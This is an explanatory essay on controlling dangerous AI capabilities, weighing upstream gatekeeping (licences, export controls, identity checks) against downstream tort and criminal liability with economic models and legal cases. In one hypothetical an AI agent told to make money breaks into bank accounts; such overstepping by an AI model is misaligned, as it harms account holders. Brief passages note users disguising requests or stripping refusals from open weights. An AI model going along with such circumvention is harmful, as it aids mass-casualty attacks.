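# Upstream gatekeeping versus downstream liability for dangerous AI capabilities

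## What is being compared

Upstream gatekeeping and downstream liability are two ways of controlling a dangerous capability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon. Upstream gatekeeping means restricting who may obtain the inputs to the capability (training data, model weights or computing power) before any harm occurs. Downstream liability means holding a person or company responsible under civil or criminal law after harm has occurred. Governments use both on older hazards. They restrict who may run a nuclear plant or buy the ingredients of a chemical weapon, and they imprison murderers and let injured people sue careless companies.

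The choice matters most for catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of a model that causes mass casualties or damage beyond what any one party could pay for. The July text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, set the threshold for such harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A large company could pay $1 billion, so the bill's definition also includes some harm for which a court could still secure compensation.

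### From data to harm

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help a novice make weapons. The ability to give such help is a good example to follow from its origin to its effects.

Upstream gatekeeping begins with training data. A model can answer questions about viruses because its training data included virology. Much of that virology is dual-use research, meaning work done for good ends whose results could also do serious harm. Scientists and journals decide what to publish. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it, then chooses what to train the model on and can filter out examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

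Computing power comes from chip makers and the cloud companies that rent out chips. The first and largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can buy on that scale without a supplier noticing. Later developers can spend less by using distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger one. Some researchers have tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, but someone must first have built the stronger model.

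Training turns these inputs into model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. The developer usually trains the model further to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with more training.

Next the developer chooses how much access to give outsiders. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code are all free to use. The biggest difference in control is between hosting a model and letting people download it. A developer that hosts its model keeps the weights on machines it controls, so it can filter requests, cut off a customer, or fix a fault for everybody at once. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and after release the developer can do none of these things. Websites can take their copies down,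 which stops casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already on private computers. The developer also loses control if the weights leak. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and the weights leaked online a week later (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024).

The user supplies the request and, for a physical attack, nearly everything else. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that the design of a new toxin is a problem only if somebody can also make and spread the toxin. Accordingly, much of the export control connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals rather than information. A firm that makes synthetic DNA to order therefore controls a step toward an attack, even though it has nothing to do with AI.

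Bernardi and colleagues separate an initial harm, such as a thief getting into a company's files, from its later impact, such as a rival state copying the weapon described in them. In a biological attack, the first infections are the initial harm and an epidemic is the later impact, and public health services work to limit the spread between the two. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the user's end of the chain and beyond "adaptation", and argue that societies will rely on them more as training gets cheaper. The computing for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of that. If this trend continues, a rule that covers every model above a fixed level of ability will apply to smaller and smaller actors.

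### Place and timing

The terms "upstream" and "downstream" combine two separate choices. One is whether a rule applies to a supplier of data or chips, to the developer, or to the user. The other is whether officials act before or after harm occurs. A victim's lawsuit against a developer follows the harm, even though the developer is near the start of the supply chain. Identity checks apply to users, at the end of the chain, before any harm occurs.

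| | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| **On the developer** | Licence to train: a company needs permission before it starts a large training run | Suit against a developer: victims claim damages for harm its model helped to cause |
| **On the user** | Identity check: a provider confirms who a customer is before granting access | Prosecution of a misuser: the state tries the person or group that deliberately used a model to cause harm |

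Measures aimed at suppliers can be classified the same way. A government can block chip exports before any harm occurs, or a victim can sue after an attack, targeting the cloud company that rented chips to the attacker.

Recent American practice is closest to the licence, although it has applied to release more than to training. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced them out of public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, then launched it widely after officials agreed. The think tank Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026), objects that the government acted without explicit authority from Congress. Bills now before Congress would provide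 some of that authority. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would reach further upstream, because a federal testing centre could hold developers to limits on the inputs to development.

Anderljung and Hazell suggest "Know Your Customer" checks on users, in which a provider compares its customers with lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and parties under US trade restrictions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise proposes limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and approved purposes. Such a check is upstream gatekeeping when it controls access to weights or computing power, but something weaker when it controls access to a chat service, because the customer never obtains the model and the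 developer can still cut the customer off.

The division into before and after is also slightly too simple. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell 2003) distinguishes three moments when the law can intervene: before an act, after the act whether or not it does harm, and after harm. A city acts at the second moment when it fines a hotel for lacking sprinklers, even though no fire has broken out. So would a regulator that fined a developer for skipping a required safety test, or a prosecutor who charged someone with attempting an attack. The second moment is valuable for catastrophic misuse because the state can punish an attempt before anyone has been killed.

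### Kinds of liability

Tort law lets an injured person sue for compensation. Under negligence, defendants pay only for harm caused by their own failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability requires them to pay for harm they cause, however careful they were. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give keeping wild animals and storing explosives in a populated area as the classic American examples of strict liability, and add that courts are reluctant to lengthen the list.

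Negligence covers fewer of a developer's decisions than strict liability does. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, imagines a driver in a heavy sports utility vehicle who hits a pedestrian. A court deciding on negligence will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking that a company used the established safety practices but not whether it should have built the system at all. Under strict liability, the developer also bears the cost of that decision.

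Criminal liability lets the state punish a wrongdoer, including with prison, and usually depends on what the wrongdoer intended or knew. Public officials bring criminal cases, whereas a victim has to bring a tort claim. Both kinds of liability depend on attribution, which means tracing a harm to the person and the model that contributed to it.

### Deterrence and denial

A threat of damages or prison deters people by making an act not worth the risk, though they can still commit it. Denial prevents an act by withholding the means. Shavell gives the example of a town that is worried about people polluting its reservoir. The town can try to catch and fine them or it can put up a fence, and the fence is better where polluters are hard to catch. Military strategists use slightly different terms. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes "punishment" and "denial" as two forms of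 deterrence, since an enemy who expects to fail may not try.

Bernardi and colleagues note that penalties work mainly by deterring people from committing an offence in the first place. Deterrence only works if the person knows of the penalty, expects to be caught and minds the consequences. Denying people access to a dangerous capability requires none of this, but it must work against everyone at once, and a single leaked set of weights can undo it.

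### Accidents, careless developers and attackers

van der Merwe and colleagues sketch three cases that show why one rule will not do for all harm from AI. In one, researchers testing a new model ask it to write a computer worm (a program that spreads by itself), and the worm escapes through a gap in the company's defences and damages machines worldwide. In another, a user tells a released model to make money and it breaks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the last, a company releases a system without properly checking how people might misuse it or fitting reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a destructive worm. They think it plausible that the developer would be liable in all three under existing American law.

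The people in these cases respond to different things. Nobody wants an accident, so better information and design can do much to prevent one, and liability mainly determines who bears the remaining loss. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, negligence law leaves that loss with the victim, while strict liability shifts it to the developer. A careless developer has usually saved money or time by skipping a precaution. It can also be found and sued, and it has assets and a future to protect, so the prospect of paying damages can make the precaution worth taking. Economists have worked out in some detail when that prospect works better than regulation.

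Attackers intend to cause harm, and the prospect of paying damages does not deter those who are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm they might cause. People planning mass murder are nearly always in that position. Prison deters some attackers, but others expect to escape or die. The main ways to stop them are to deny them the capability and to arrest them before they attack. The criminal's worm involves two wrongdoers, however, and a court can still reach the careless company even if the criminal has vanished.

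Proposals for AI liability often cover less deliberate misuse than their names suggest. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would make the developer liable when a model does something that would be a tort if a human did it, unless the user or someone who modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The bill therefore would not cover a terrorist who deliberately uses the model to cause harm. The liability part of the SAFE AI Act draft, as Hashim and colleagues summarise it, concerns a model's unintended actions against third parties, which describes a malfunction better than an attack. These rules may work for accidents, but they provide little evidence about whether liability would protect against catastrophic misuse.

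### Three tests

Any of these rules can be judged by the harm it prevents, its cost to legitimate work, and the user surveillance it brings. Anderljung and Hazell combine the first two in what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Their measure multiplies two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

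A product above 1 means that the rule prevents more harm than it costs in lost benefits. (Their text also defines targetedness the other way up, as lost use divided by prevented misuse, but only the version in the equation gives a higher score to a better rule.)

Suppose one use in a million is an attempt at mass murder, and each attempt does ten million times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. The value ratio is then 10. A filter that fully blocks half the attempts and 1 percent of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 50. The product is 500, so the filter prevents 500 times as much harm as the good it blocks. Now suppose the same filter is used against petty fraud, where one use in a thousand is a misuse and each misuse does only five times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. The product falls to 0.25, so the filter blocks four times as much good as the harm it prevents.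 Real tools can be much less targeted. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI detector for machine-written text that had a true positive rate of 26 percent and a false positive rate of 9 percent, a ratio of just under 3.

For catastrophic misuse, the value ratio is hard to estimate because nobody can reliably predict the number of future attacks. If that guess is off by a factor of a thousand, so is the answer. The drawbacks of removing a capability are easier to see. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a model without virology knowledge, which is less useful to terrorists but also to students and to scientists working on disease.

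User surveillance needs a separate test because it can increase while the other two results improve. It means collecting or keeping information about identifiable users or what they do with a model, whether or not they are suspected of anything. An identity check collects such information from every customer, while a limit on training data requires none. Anderljung and Hazell observe that a provider can target its filters better by tracking each user's behaviour across many outputs, because a run of odd requests may be much stronger evidence of misuse than a single one. The provider then blocks fewer honest users by mistake, but keeps a longer record of every user.

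## When the threat of damages makes people careful

A company that must pay for the accidents it causes has a reason to prevent them, as long as prevention costs less than it saves. Economists call the money and effort spent on prevention "care". Taking too little care allows accidents that would have been cheap to prevent, while taking too much diverts money from better uses. The best level of care minimizes the sum of its cost and the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause.

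Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) begins with the simplest case, in which an injurer knows the risk, can pay for any harm and is always sued. Strict liability and negligence then both produce the best level of care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both the care and the harm, so whatever is cheapest for the injurer is also cheapest for society. Under negligence, an injurer who takes the care that the court requires owes the victim nothing, so if the court requires the best level of care, meeting that requirement is the injurer's cheapest option. Negligence is harder for courts to apply, though, because they must determine what care would have been best and what care the injurer took, while under strict liability they need to know only how large the harm was.

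Negligence also lets people do too much of a risky activity. Suppose the best care before releasing a model costs $9 million and still leaves $10 million of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful developer pays only the $9 million, so it will release a model that earns $12 million, even though the release costs society $19 million. Under strict liability, it would not release the model. The same problem arises with Weil's driver in the heavy car.

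### Damages or rules in advance

In practice an injurer may misjudge the risk, lack the money to pay damages or never face a suit. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation on these points and on the cost of running each system. Regulation here means a rule that people must satisfy before they act, and upstream gatekeeping is a strict form of it.

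People taking a risk often know more about it than a regulator does, which favours liability because it leaves decisions about care to them. Someone cutting down a tree in a backyard can see that it might hit the neighbour's garage, and no regulator could know as much about that tree. Regulation does better where the danger is obvious to everyone, like speeding past a school, or where judging it takes expertise that private parties lack, as with many health hazards. AI developers build and test their own models, so they should know more about them than an official does. But their tests have not always settled whether a model would help a novice make weapons, and a government may know more about what a novice would still need to make one, so it is hard to say which side knows more about the risk.

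The threat of damages is weaker when an injurer cannot pay for all the harm. A hotel fire or a collapsing dam can easily cost more than the owner has, and a mass-casualty attack could cost more still. An injurer may also escape suit because nobody can trace the harm, because it appears only decades later, or because it is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worthwhile to sue. Shavell gives the example of lung cancer, which might come from a workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Harm involving AI can also be hard to trace. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer has no record of the requests, and investigators may never learn which model was used.

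Liability costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator also has to check people who would never have hurt anyone. If proper care removed a risk completely, liability would cost nothing to administer. This advantage is probably small for the most capable models, because few companies can afford to train them and inspecting those companies costs little compared with the harm at stake. The advantage would grow if thousands of developers could afford to train such models.

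Shavell finds that societies have loosely followed his theory, leaving everyday accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. He accepts that interest groups also influence the choice. Dangerous AI capabilities look more like the regulated hazards on two of the four factors, the ability to pay damages and the chance of escaping suit.

### The choice as a formula

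Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts everything except running costs into a small mathematical model. Under liability, each party picks its level of care x to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here x is spending on care and p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending. The harm from an accident is h, the party's assets are y, and q is the probability that a party that causes harm is sued. A party that is sued pays min(h, y), the smaller of harm and assets, because it cannot pay more than it owns. Liability in the model is strict, and every suit succeeds.

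Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm it would do. A party facing liability instead minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where q is the probability that it is sued after an accident and y is its assets. The two expressions match only if victims always sue and the party can pay in full. Otherwise the party takes too little care. Still, a party that could do more harm will take more care, up to the limit of its assets, because it knows its own h.

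The regulator in the model knows how harm varies across the industry but cannot tell one party from another. It therefore must set a single standard, and the best one is the care that would suit a party of average risk. Safe parties then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Shavell proves that regulation works better than liability if q or y is low enough, or if the parties are sufficiently alike, and that liability works better otherwise.

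### Two developers

An invented example shows how easily the answer can change. Let p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x) be the chance of an accident when a developer spends x million dollars on care. A developer that spends nothing has a 10 percent chance of an accident, and one that spends $9 million has a 1 percent chance. Half of the developers would cause $1 billion of harm in an accident, and the other half would cause $49 billion.

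The best level of care is where the last million spent reduces expected harm by a million. That happens when 0.1h/(1 + x)² = 1, or x = √(0.1h) − 1. The safer developer should therefore spend 9 and the more dangerous one 69. Average harm is 25,000, so the best single standard is 49. Under liability, q · min(h, y) replaces h in this formula. In the table, each developer has assets of 25,000.

| | Care, safer developer | Care, more dangerous developer | Average total cost |
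|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal** | 9 | 69 | 79 |
| **One standard for all** | 49 | 49 | 99 |
| **Liability, 36 percent chance of suit** | 5 | 29 | 107 |
| **Liability, 64 percent chance of suit** | 7 | 39 | 90.5 |

The standard is cheaper if victims can sue after 36 percent of accidents, but liability is cheaper if they can sue after 64 percent. The two cost the same at about 46 percent. The technology, the harm and the developers' wealth are the same in the last two rows, so better attribution alone is enough to make liability the cheaper option.

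Liability can cost less overall than the standard and still make the largest accident more likely. The more dangerous developer, whose accident would do $49 billion of harm, has a 0.20 percent chance of an accident under the standard and a 0.25 percent chance under liability, even when q is 64 percent. Liability costs less overall there because it spares the safer developer from spending 49 when 9 would be enough. Raising q further could at best match the standard for the dangerous developer, which has only $25 billion to lose and so would spend 49 even if a suit were certain. Someone who cared mainly about preventing the largest accidents could therefore prefer the standard even where liability costs less overall.

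The other two conditions in Shavell's result, differences between developers and the size of their assets, also affect the comparison. If every developer would do harm of 25,000, the standard of 49 would be right for all of them and would cost 99, whereas liability with a 64 percent chance of suit would cost 101.5. Liability's advantage in the table therefore comes from the difference between the developers. With the original two developers and certain suit, liability costs more than the standard once assets fall below about $11 billion.

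Shavell's own example has smaller stakes, with harm anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard requires $86.12 of care. Liability beats that standard when parties have $70,000 and a 65 percent chance of facing suit, but loses to it at $60,000 and 50 percent. (Using both instruments together is often better than either alone.)

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows of a danger the parties don't, such as one common to the whole industry. If the danger is much greater than the parties believe, liability produces too little care even from those who are rich and certain to be sued, because people guard only against risks they know about. A government laboratory could be in the regulator's position if it discovered a new way to use a model to make a weapon, at least until it told the developers. He assumes that such technical knowledge is sometimes hard to pass on, and when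 it concerns weapons, there may also be security reasons to keep it secret.

No one knows p(x) or q for frontier AI, so the model cannot determine which approach is better there. Under the model, a supporter of liability has to show that investigators can usually trace the harm, that developers can pay for most of it, and that developers differ enough for a common standard to waste a lot of money.

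### When the defendant cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examines injurers whose assets are too small to pay for the harm they cause. To an injurer with $30,000, liability of $100,000 is no worse than liability of $30,000. Because such a judgment-proof injurer doesn't bear the remaining $70,000, it takes too little care and engages in too much of the risky activity. Shavell imagines an electric company with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only what it has, so it may build a plant that it would have rejected if it had to bear the full risk.

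Injurers are less likely to take too little care under negligence than under strict liability. Extra care under strict liability only lowers the chance of having to pay, while an injurer who reaches the level of care required under negligence owes nothing, so the reward for reaching that level is much larger. Injurers will therefore take the required care under negligence even when their assets are somewhat less than the harm they might do, whereas under strict liability they would take too little.

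Suppose the chance of suit is 64 percent and the court correctly requires the more dangerous developer to spend 69 on care. Under strict liability, this developer spends 39. Under negligence, it would expect to pay another 40 in damages if it spent 39, for a total of 79. It spends 69 instead, because it then owes nothing. The safer developer also complies, so average cost falls to the ideal 79. If the chance of suit is 36 percent, however, the dangerous developer's best careless plan costs only 59, including expected damages. That is less than the 69 it would spend to comply, so it again takes too little care.

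This advantage depends on the court being able to identify the right level of care for each developer, which the regulator in Shavell's model cannot do. A court is helped by examining one developer after the event, with documents and witnesses. But if it set the requirement at 49 for everyone, it would repeat the regulator's mistake.

Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Barbara Mangan raise a different objection in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. Negligent injurers can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care, so they pay only for the extra accidents their carelessness causes. In the example with a 64 percent chance of suit, the dangerous developer would spend 39 and expect to pay about 17 in damages. The total of 56 is less than the 69 it would cost to comply, so the negligence rule loses its advantage. A developer sued over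 an attack could well argue that the attacker would have got past a better filter too.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also separate two problems that earlier work had treated as one. A chance of escaping suit reduces expected damages by the same proportion for everyone, while limited assets cap them. The cap greatly affects the dangerous developer in the table but not the safer one. Limited assets can even lead to too much care, because victims can't take money that has already been spent on precautions. This is unlikely to matter for a developer that has billions in assets and spends millions on precautions.

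Whether real developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he finds it very implausible that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many of the start-ups plausibly could not pay. OpenAI's position was unclear, because investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion the year before, and after a disaster its investors might have put in more money or tried to withdraw. These companies' finances change quickly, so the answer for any one start-up may already be different.

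Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the main distortion in the industry but concluded that it was not. The simple model counts only the money a company has now and leaves out future profits, what the company would lose through bankruptcy, and motives other than money. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. A company that expects large profits has more to lose than its bank balance, which should make it more careful than the model predicts. But if its leaders think that winning the race for customers is worth almost any risk, damages may have little effect on them even when the company can pay. Trout's $20 billion example also tests only what insurers can cover, and an engineered epidemic could cost far more.

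Shavell lists several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements and direct regulation of safety. Another is criminal punishment, because someone with no money to lose may still fear prison.

### A person who wants the harm

The analysis so far covers accidents, where the party in the formula would rather not cause harm and decides how much to spend on avoiding it. A misuser intends the harm, so they choose whether to attack rather than how much care to take. That choice depends on whether the benefit to them exceeds the expected penalty.

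*Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell 2003) lists three things that weaken the threat of a money penalty: the offender has few assets, is likely to escape, or gains a lot from the act. All three can apply to someone planning mass murder. Suppose an attacker has $50,000 and a 50 percent chance of being sued. The expected damages are $25,000, whether the attack does $1 million or $1 trillion of harm. An attacker with no assets would pay nothing, and one who expects to die is unlikely to care what a court takes from the estate.

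When the risk is an accident, a larger harm h gives a solvent party a stronger reason to be careful. But Shavell notes that for someone who wants to hurt people, a larger harm is also a larger benefit. An AI model that made an attack more destructive would therefore give the attacker more reason to act, and damages would not rise to match because they are limited by the attacker's assets.

### When prison deters

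The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats crime as a choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect to be better off than they would be by spending their time on something else. Let c be the chance of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, Y the income from the offence and U a measure of how well off a person is at a given income. The offence is then worth

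c · U(Y − f) + (1 − c) · U(Y)

and the threat of punishment deters anyone for whom this is less than the value of the best alternative. Becker includes "psychic" income in Y, so satisfaction from revenge or from serving a cause counts along with money. For a person who is indifferent to risk, the condition becomes much simpler: the chance of conviction times the punishment must exceed the net gain from the offence. A gain worth five years in prison requires an expected sentence of more than five years. If the chance of conviction is 10 percent, the sentence has to be longer than 50 years.

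According to Becker, a state that cared only about deterrence could cut offences almost at will by raising the chance of conviction close to 1 and setting the punishment above the gain. It stops short because police, courts and prisons cost money. Becker therefore looks for the number of offences that minimizes the combined losses from crime and enforcement, which is usually above zero. He also reports estimates for seven serious crimes in which offenders responded more to the probability of conviction than to the length of the sentence. This evidence suggests that better forensic work would deter attackers more than longer sentences would. Shavell mentions a suggestive parallel in poison, another weapon that was once hard to trace. Poisonings became less common as toxicology improved.

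Becker's condition fails in several ways when the offence is a mass-casualty attack. The offender's gain may exceed any punishment the state can impose. Shavell gives the example of a person who values an act at 200, when the act does harm of 1,000 and the worst available punishment is equivalent to a loss of 100. Even certain conviction would not stop this person. The offender may also be indifferent to punishment. A writer for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, observed in 2004 that the threat of later punishment cannot deter suicide attackers. In the formula, f is close to zero for such people whatever the sentence.

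A low chance of conviction makes it hard to deter even attackers who fear prison. The required sentence is the gain divided by the chance of conviction, so as that chance falls, the sentence soon exceeds a human lifetime. Deterrence also depends on what the offender believes the chance is, and some people act without considering it.

The law can improve these odds by punishing attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the state punishes only successful attacks, nine in ten attackers go unpunished. Punishing failed attempts too could raise the chance of punishment up to tenfold. Prison also stops people from offending while they are inside, whether or not the threat of it would have deterred them. This is the only way prison can help against a suicidal attacker, and it works only if the police make an arrest before the attack.

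Many misusers are easier to deter. An extortionist who threatens to release a pathogen wants to live and spend the money, and a plot may need helpers who do not share the leader's wish to die. Threatening these people with criminal punishment can reduce the number of attacks. But while deterring 99 out of 100 would-be burglars is a great success, if the one misuser in 100 who is not deterred is planning an epidemic, most of the expected harm may remain.

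### Threatening the developer instead

Damages can influence a developer even when they cannot deter the attacker. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the main American proposals as relying on negligence claims against developers for harm that customers do to third parties. The formula for accidents then applies, with x as the developer's spending on safeguards against misuse and p(x) as the chance that somebody uses its model in an attack.

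The fit is imperfect because attackers can choose which model to use. If one developer improves its safeguards, an accident with its model becomes less likely and no other model becomes more dangerous. But an attacker it turns away may try a competitor or download an open-weight model. The developer's own p(x) falls, as do the damages it can expect to pay, but the public is safer only to the extent that the alternatives are worse or harder to use. Damages would have their full effect only if they reached the developer of the capable model with the weakest safeguards, and that developer may be the one with the least money or the one furthest from an American court.

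## Who can be held liable when a user does the harm

The threat of damages makes a developer more careful only if a court might order it to pay for someone else's crime. American courts have sometimes ordered landlords and explosives dealers to do so, but they have often held only the criminal responsible.

Suppose a developer sells online access to its model, and a small software firm uses the model to build a laboratory assistant. One of the firm's customers gets past the safeguards by disguising his requests and obtains the help he needs to make a toxin. He releases it in a railway station and kills 200 people. Investigators find his chats, so they know which model he used. In a second version, he downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards.

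### The user and the application firm

Prosecutors can charge the user with murder and weapons offences, and the victims' families can sue him for wrongful death. Having had help from an AI system is not a defence. But he almost certainly cannot pay the damages, so the families need another defendant.

The killer's guilt may reduce what the other defendants owe. In many states the jury divides responsibility into percentages, and a defendant may pay only its own share. If the jury assigned 90 percent to the killer and 10 percent to the developer, the families would recover only a tenth of their losses from the developer. Other states let them collect everything from any one defendant. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise case law and influence judges, favours full liability for a defendant who failed to protect people against the very crime that occurred. Juries sometimes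 put most of the blame on someone other than the criminal. In 2005 a New York jury found the Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, 68 percent responsible for the 1993 bombing there, and the bombers 32 percent. The state's highest court later threw the case out because the Port Authority had governmental immunity, a defence that a private developer would lack.

The application firm's liability depends on what it did with the model. If it switched off a filter or ignored warnings about this customer, the families have a good negligence claim. If it passed the model through unchanged, fault is harder to show, and a small firm could not pay damages for 200 deaths anyway. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would often shift the case to the developer. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), firms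 that deploy an AI system could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask the court to drop them from the case if the developer is available and solvent.

### Duty, breach and factual cause

To win a negligence claim against the developer, the families must prove that it owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach in fact caused the deaths, and that the causal link was close enough to support legal liability.

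In general, nobody has a duty to stop a stranger's crime, but people must take reasonable care over risks they create themselves. The families therefore have a stronger argument if they complain that the developer supplied the help, which was its own act, than if they complain that it failed to call the police, which requires a special relationship between the parties. The best-known example of such a relationship is in *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision in which California's Supreme Court required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens.

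Lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, test the weaker kind of claim. In February 2026 an 18-year-old there killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account because it was worried by how she used it, but she opened a second one (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The victims and their families say OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police. Staff had discussed doing so and decided against it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI replies that no law required a report and that it does not have a therapist's duty to warn. If it loses on that point, developers will have a reason to watch their users more closely.

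Other plaintiffs have framed the duty around access, arguing in a complaint quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that OpenAI must not "provide, restore, or continue access" for users it should know are likely to endanger others. This argument would help the families in the hypothetical case only if the developer had some warning about the user. Otherwise, they would have to argue that the model was too dangerous to offer to the public with such weak safeguards.

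The usual test for breach, which Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, resembles the economists' reasoning. A developer is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a better filter costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack by one in 10,000. The filter prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, so omitting it is negligent. No court will have such figures for an AI model, so lawyers will argue about what other developers do. Evidence that others also omit the precaution helps a defendant but does not rule out negligence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court found tugboats unseaworthy for lacking working radios, even though most of the industry did not carry them.

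A developer can also defend itself by citing how its model responded to the user. According to IT之家, OpenAI says in the Tumbler Ridge litigation that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and advised her to seek help more than 500 times. Those numbers are good evidence that the safeguards often worked, but a plaintiff could argue that the refusals gave the company more than 1,800 warnings about the shooter.

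Factual cause may be the hardest element. The families must show that the attack probably would not have happened if the developer had taken proper care. The developer will answer that the attacker would have succeeded anyway, perhaps with another model. OpenAI has evidence of this kind. It says that after a run of safety responses, the shooter wrote that she disliked the new ChatGPT and would use other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. Courts make an exception when two causes operate together and either would have been enough, as when two fires merge and burn down a house, but the exception does not cover a rival model that the attacker never used.

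"Probably" means more than a 50 percent chance. The families therefore recover in full if a better filter would have stopped 60 percent of attackers like this one, but recover nothing if it would have stopped 40 percent. The same applies after every similar attack, so under ordinary rules a developer can leave out a filter that would prevent 40 percent of attacks and owe nothing. This is a serious weakness when each attack could kill hundreds of people.

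### When a crime breaks the chain

Proximate cause limits liability to harm that is closely enough connected to the defendant's fault. A deliberate crime by someone else can break that connection, and lawyers then call it a superseding cause. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a crime is usually a superseding cause if the defendant merely created an opportunity for it. It is not one if the defendant should have realised that somebody was likely to take the opportunity, or if the danger of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a landlord who leaves the front door of an apartment building unlocked in an area with frequent robberies can still be liable for a robbery inside, because the risk of robbery is what made leaving the door unlocked negligent.

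Three American cases about terrorism show how much depends on foreseeability:

- After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Port Authority sued companies whose fertilizer the bombers had used. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. The bombers had turned an ordinary product into something quite different, and the makers had no duty to prevent this.
- Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing also sued a fertilizer maker and lost. The appeals court treated the bombing as a superseding cause that the company could not have foreseen.
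- After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a New York judge refused to dismiss claims against the airlines and Boeing. Hijackers breaking into the cockpit were a danger that Boeing should have foreseen when it designed the door.

The developer in the hypothetical case is closer to Boeing than to the fertilizer makers. AI companies test their models for weapons knowledge and publish policies naming the danger, so they can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable. Their safeguards are meant to stop this kind of user. The model also supplied the expertise, which the fertilizer bombers had to find themselves. The developer's better argument is that it sold a general tool, that nearly everyone used it honestly, and that the attacker still had to obtain materials and do the work.

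### Negligence, defective products and dangerous activities

The families can also try two theories on which they need not prove carelessness in the ordinary sense.

| | What the families must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | The developer took too little care and this caused the deaths | Proving that better safeguards would have stopped this attacker |
| **Product liability** | The model had a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous, and the defect caused the deaths | Persuading the court that a model is a product |
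| **Abnormally dangerous activity** | The developer's activity stayed highly dangerous despite reasonable care, was not in common use, and caused the deaths | Persuading the court to add AI to a short list |

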